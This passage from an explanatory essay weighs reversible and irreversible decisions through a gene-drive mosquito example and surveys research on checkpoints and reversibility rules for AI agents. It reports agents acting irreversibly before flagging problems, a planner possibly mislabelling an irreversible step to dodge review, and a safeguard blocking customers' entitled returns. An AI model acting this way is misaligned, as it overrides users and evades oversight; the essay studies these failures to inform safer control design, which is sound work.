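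Using the lowest believable probability avoids this, but the ministry still has to choose a range. If the range is 70 to 90 percent, the release is worth between −20 and +60, so a ministry that uses the lowest figure will refuse it. If the range is 0 to 100 percent, the rule becomes maximin. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) examines further formal problems with precautionary rules when probabilities are unknown.

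*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes, even when their probabilities are known, is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. A ministry that put the chance of failure at exactly 20 percent but weighted it as 30 percent would value the release at −20 and refuse.

Either attitude could make the ministry reject a release that ordinary weighing would approve. If it refuses because it doesn't trust the 80 percent figure, strong evidence for it should change its mind. But if it refuses because it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, that evidence should make no difference, and it will need a safer plan or a higher chance of success.

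## Can a plan be made reversible before it is approved?

A ministry that needs a safer plan may be able to modify the one it has. The loss of 300 arises because nobody can recall the insect once it is released, and it can do damage everywhere it spreads. If the ministry can rearrange the work to put less at risk, it needs less confidence in the plan to approve it.

### Put the irreversible step last

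Before the release, staff have to breed the insects, survey the bats and fish, train field teams and win the agreement of neighbouring countries. The ministry can stop any of these jobs, so it can approve them now at little risk and decide on the release separately.

The order of steps matters because any step may reveal a fault. Suppose a plan has one irreversible step and nine reversible ones, each with an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a serious fault. Leaving the irreversible step until last gives the approver about a 37 percent chance of finding a fault before taking it, compared with no chance if it goes first.

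*CoAgent* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as databases, email and payment services. When several agents work together, the system delays any irreversible action, such as a payment, until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

Not every plan allows this order. Nobody can find out how a reservoir behaves until they have flooded the valley.

### Prepare the undo beforehand

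People often have to prepare a way to undo an action before they take it. In *CoAgent*, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents and keeps a script that can restore it. Nobody could write that script afterwards, because the deletion would have destroyed the information it needs.

The ministry could similarly keep a colony of unmodified mosquitoes and return them to the wild if the bats began to starve. But if the gene drive were still circulating, it would spread through the returned insects too, so the colony would be a useful backup only if there were somewhere free of the drive to release them.

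When people can't restore the earlier state, they may still be able to compensate for the harm. Suppose a recovery programme would cut the loss from a bad release from 300 to 200. The confidence threshold would fall from 75 to about 67 percent, and releasing the mosquitoes now would be worth 40 instead of 20. The ministry should therefore be willing to pay up to 20 to have the programme ready if it had to decide now or never.

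*Task-State Governance* (2026) warns of an "illusion of complete reversibility" when software offers a single undo button for a mixture of actions. The display it proposes shows people which effects the button will not reverse.

### Approve each final step separately

Splitting a plan achieves little if one approval covers all of it. If the ministry approves everything in January, the release may go ahead in December whatever the bat survey finds. The ministry needs to decide again just before the release, using what it has learned.

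Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, built a checkpoint of this kind for AI agents. It blocks a binding action unless a separate AI model, which can't see the agent's reasoning, judges that the user has explicitly approved that action. The checkpoint also looks for missing information and tries to confirm facts the action depends on.

One study tested a checkpoint with seven AI models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer administration. Without the checkpoint, the agents avoided between 51 and 80 percent of the hazardous actions. With it, they avoided between 87.5 and 91 percent and still completed 75 to 92 percent of the safe tasks. Written instructions to be careful were less reliable. They reduced the share of safe tasks that one model, GPT-4o, completed from 79 to 4 percent.

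There were only 24 safe tasks, so those percentages are rough. A 90 percent success rate would also be too low for a plan with many dangerous steps, because each one adds another chance of failure.

### A trial with mosquitoes that do not spread

Suppose the planner can also supply mosquitoes that carry a genetic change that suppresses the population without spreading. Fewer of their offspring survive, and the change disappears within a few generations once staff stop releasing the mosquitoes. The ministry could try them in one valley for a year, at a cost of 5.

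Suppose also that the 20 percent chance of a bad plan consists of 12 percentage points for harm from losing the mosquitoes, such as starving bats, and 8 points for harm from the spread itself, such as the gene drive crossing into a related species. The trial always reveals harm from losing the mosquitoes and never reveals harm from the spread. If the ministry releases the gene drive only after a clean trial, the trial is worth:

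0.9 × (0.80 × 100 − 0.08 × 300) − 5 = about 45

That is more than twice the 20 from releasing the gene drive now. After a clean trial, the ministry would be about 91 percent confident in the plan. The trial would be worth running even if it exposed only about one bad plan in seven.

A trial can also turn a refusal into a possible release. If the ministry started at 60 percent confidence, with the same mix of dangers, it would refuse to release the gene drive today. A clean trial would raise its confidence to about 79 percent, so running the trial would be worth about 6. If the ministry started at 50 percent, a clean trial would raise its confidence to only 71 percent. It would still refuse, so the trial would waste 5.

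The trial provides no evidence about how far the gene drive would travel, whether it would stay in one species, or whether wild mosquitoes would become resistant to it. More trials of this kind could not raise the ministry's confidence above 91 percent.

Even the bats are harder to study than these figures imply, because in a one-valley trial they can fly to the next valley to feed, while a gene drive might leave them nowhere to go. If the trial missed half of the plans that harm wildlife in this way, the trial would be worth about 29, and a clean result would raise the ministry's confidence to only 85 percent.

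A trial is also worth less if another good check is coming. Waiting a year for the verifier from the earlier examples is worth 54. If the verifier caught every kind of fault equally often, also running the trial that year would raise the value only to about 55.

The ministry might also decide never to move on to the gene drive. Suppose regular releases of the non-spreading insects are worth 40 if they work well and −10 if they don't. At 80 percent confidence they are worth 30 on average, which is more than an immediate gene-drive release is worth, even though the possible benefit is less than half as large. However, somebody has to keep paying for the releases.

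### Deploy, pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the same choice for a company considering adopting AI. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and the model's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

The company can deploy a system today, run a pilot or wait a year. Deploying earns money immediately, but the company can't recover the cost of installation, and its system may not benefit much from later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the company learns how to use AI and can still decide against deployment a year later. Waiting costs nothing and lets the company see how good next year's AI is before deciding, but the company learns nothing about its own operations.

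With a scaling factor set to 1, as in Tewari's example, the three choices are worth:

Deploy = k × m − I + δ × (k + d) × (m + ρ × (μ − m))

Pilot = −p + δ × E[max((k + ℓ) × M − I, 0)]

Wait = δ × E[max(k × M − I, 0)]

Here m is the quality of today's AI, M is the uncertain quality of next year's AI, and μ is the average of M. The company's skill at using AI is k, which rises by d if the company deploys and by ℓ if it runs a pilot. Installation costs I, the pilot costs p, and δ discounts next year's money. Finally, ρ is the share of the improvement in AI that a system installed today can absorb.

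The table sets today's quality at 1. The first row follows from the formulas, and Tewari gives the values in the others.

| Average quality next year | Share of improvement absorbed | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20% | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
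| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |

Deploying is the best choice when the system already earns a lot or can incorporate most later improvements. A pilot is better than waiting only when the skill it builds adds more value to next year's decision than the pilot costs. When the average quality is 1.8, that skill is worth about 0.22 and the pilot costs 0.12. Waiting is best when neither a pilot nor deployment would recover its cost.

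Faster AI progress can be a reason to pilot a plan rather than deploy it. At 20 percent absorption, raising next year's average quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds about 0.11 to the value of deploying and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. More uncertainty about next year's AI strengthens the case for waiting, as in Bernanke's model, and here it also strengthens the case for piloting.

Two of these lessons apply to catastrophic risks. A pilot, like any other test, is valuable only to the extent that it improves the later decision. Tewari, like Bostrom, also recommends deciding beforehand what to do after each possible result.

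In the model, the company can lose no more than its installation cost by deploying, or the cost of the pilot by piloting. This limit does not apply to dangerous technologies, because a pilot can cause the disaster it was supposed to test for. If the ministry spent 5 to try the spreading mosquitoes on an island, with a 5 percent chance of an escape that caused a loss of 300, the risk of escape would add 15 to the trial's expected cost, for a total of 20.

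Tewari also assumes that the company doesn't mind taking risks and knows in advance how much it will learn. In the model, a pilot always makes the company more capable, whereas the ministry's trial is useful mainly because it might reveal problems with the plan, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

### Which actions can an AI agent undo?

Software researchers have begun to sort the actions of AI agents by how well people can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, with a rule for each.

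| Class | What people can recover | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changed nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Possibly the earlier state, with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
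| R4, irreversible | Neither the earlier state nor an acceptable equivalent | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that AI agents can use. They put the 333 tools that only read information in R0, and 115 of the other 203 (57 percent) in R4. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter.

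Asking for approval also takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of one AI model and found that 1,209 ordinary runs would have needed 1,904 approvals. In the runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent, the rules would have paused all 29 traceable harmful actions. A simpler rule, which paused the agent only when it tried to change something, would have caught 18. The full rules would have caught the other 11 only because they counted visits to web pages as a way for information to leak out.

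### Scoring the way back

Researchers were studying reversible actions before today's AI agents existed. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained systems to return to their starting state, and Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained one to learn about reversibility by predicting which events come before others.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a list of rules that people write by hand. Before an agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of further actions that would reverse the effects. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, compensation scores lower, depending on what people would lose, and a step with no remedy scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or it can't find a complete sequence.

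An approver can inspect the proposed steps for undoing the action, which is more informative than a bare assurance that the action is safe. But POLAR doesn't run those steps to check that they work, and its rules may be wrong.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task-completion score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains were for weaker models on the airline tasks, while most of the shop results got worse. POLAR often blocked agents from processing returns or exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may have been entitled to request.

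These scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. In a separate airline test, a version that blocked almost every change did about as well as the full system, so the experiment doesn't show that searching for a way to undo a change was better than blocking it.

### Why a better planner cannot remove the cost

If an irreversible step goes wrong, it is tempting to hope that a cleverer planner will find a way out. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that it can't. They consider an agent whose user changes the instructions halfway through a task, when one of its earlier actions conflicts with the new request:

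- If the agent only read a file, it has nothing to undo.
- If it created a file, it can delete the file at almost no cost.
- If it booked a ticket, it can't restore the earlier state exactly, but it can cancel for a fee. Any agent in that position has to pay for some form of compensation.
- If it settled a payment that nobody can reverse or make up for, no agent can fully meet the new request.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so a better planner would face the same difficulties. Zhai and colleagues conclude that people must either change the tools, by adding ways to reverse or compensate for actions, or postpone the irreversible steps.

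The proof is short because the definitions already contain most of the conclusion. It applies only to actions the agent has already taken, so a better planner might still foresee the conflict or reach the goal by a safer route. It might also invent a remedy, such as a second gene drive that stops the first, but then the original step was not irreversible in the sense the proof requires.

Zhai and colleagues also tested ways of responding to such changes, in 1,008 runs with simulated tools. Their method goes back to the earliest conflicting action, undoes or compensates for what it can, and continues from there. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for the quality of the result, close to the 3.17 from starting again, and discarded an average of 0.8 steps instead of 11.4. Agents that knew the final instructions from the start scored higher, at 3.79.

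One measure of a task is the share of its available tools whose effects are harmless or exactly reversible. An approver should be careful with this figure because it counts all tools equally, so a plan that used 99 such tools and one gene-drive release would score 99 percent.

### Do AI agents know when not to act?

An approver might hope that the planner, or the agents carrying out its plan, will stop before taking an irreversible step they shouldn't. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or question the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing name, a contradiction or a sign of danger. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

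The best of 17 AI models passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the models averaged about 46 percent. They acted correctly on 81 percent of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59 percent of those they should have refused or questioned. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only asked for information.

Agents acted first and refused afterwards in 2.6 percent of the runs where they should have held back. For example, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The warning was accurate, but the traveller would already have lost the seat.

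*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes similar behaviour when two records match a user's request. In one test, Qwen3.5-27B cancelled one record and then mentioned the other in 63 percent of the runs in which it acted. Most of the other agents that acted mentioned the second match even less often.

Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that how well a model performed a task had little to do with whether it stopped when it should. The ministry therefore needs a control that can hold back the release even if the planner doesn't.

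### What an undo cannot restore

Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, which is why Waghmare and Sufi class disclosure as irreversible. If the ministry published the design of its gene drive and then cancelled the release, someone else could still build the drive.

Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other writer's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

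An action that is reversible in its first year can become irreversible without any further action, because people come to depend on a change the longer it lasts. After ten years without malaria, families may have moved into the valley, clinics may have closed, and adults who once had some immunity may have lost it. Stopping the programme would then leave residents worse off than if it had never begun.

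Steps that are each reversible may also be irreversible together. Suppose the gene drive seems to be working, so the ministry stops spraying, cancels its order for bed nets and dismisses its malaria nurses. It could reverse any one of these decisions if the other two programmes were still running. But if it has ended all three and the gene drive then fails, it has no working programme to fall back on. As with the low-stakes decisions earlier, a reviewer who approves each step separately can miss the harm they do together.

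POLAR's score can miss this too, because the score depends only on the weakest step. Ten steps that each score 0.855 have a combined score of 0.855, but if those scores were independent chances of recovery, the chance of recovering from all ten would be about 21 percent.

### Who decides which steps are reversible?

All these methods fail if someone puts an irreversible step in the wrong class. A planner might do this by mistake, or it might call a release a "field trial" to avoid a stricter review, just as it might invent a deadline.

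Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels for 481 software tools with the hints supplied by the tools' makers and found differences for 118. For 20 of those, the hints would have let an agent use the tool without asking, while Waghmare and Sufi's labels required approval. Nobody has established which are right, but the technical standard for the hints warns against trusting them unless they come from a trusted source.

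*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has the software that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, classify each action as reversible or irreversible. The software counts an action as irreversible if it can't restore the earlier state by itself. Waghmare and Sufi also treat an action as irreversible when they have no information about it. The ministry could follow the same rule and require the planner's team to provide evidence for every step it calls reversible.

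Checking a few labels at random would not be enough. Suppose a planner labels 45 steps as reversible and 3 of those labels are wrong. If outside experts check 10 of the 45, they have about a 54 percent chance of finding at least one error. They should start with steps that release something, publish something or affect people outside the ministry, and then examine the steps' combined effects. Where possible, they should test the reversal on a small scale instead of accepting a description of it.

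### From software to mosquitoes

Most of these experiments used simulated tools or small test files, so researchers could copy the earlier state, repeat the test and compare the results exactly. Even some ordinary software doesn't allow this. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, left out saving and restoring the whole system as a recovery method because testers can't save the state of a remote payment service.

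The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a plan for a forest or a government would go wrong. Agents that cancel a flight too early give approvers a reason to be careful with larger decisions, but successfully undoing a change in a database is weak evidence that anyone could undo a change to an ecosystem.

Political changes are difficult to reverse for a different reason, which is that people respond to them. A government that gives land to settlers can sign an order taking it back, but the settlers may sue, vote against it or refuse to leave. Even with a complete record of who owned the land before, the government may no longer have the power to return it to them.

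Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration are useful outside software. The gene drive meets none of them, since nobody has a complete record of the ecosystem, the ministry can't recall the insects, and they may already have affected other countries before it tries. The non-spreading mosquitoes don't fully meet the conditions either, because the ministry can't bring back a bat that starved during the trial. But it can stop releasing them, and wild mosquitoes from nearby valleys would probably return.
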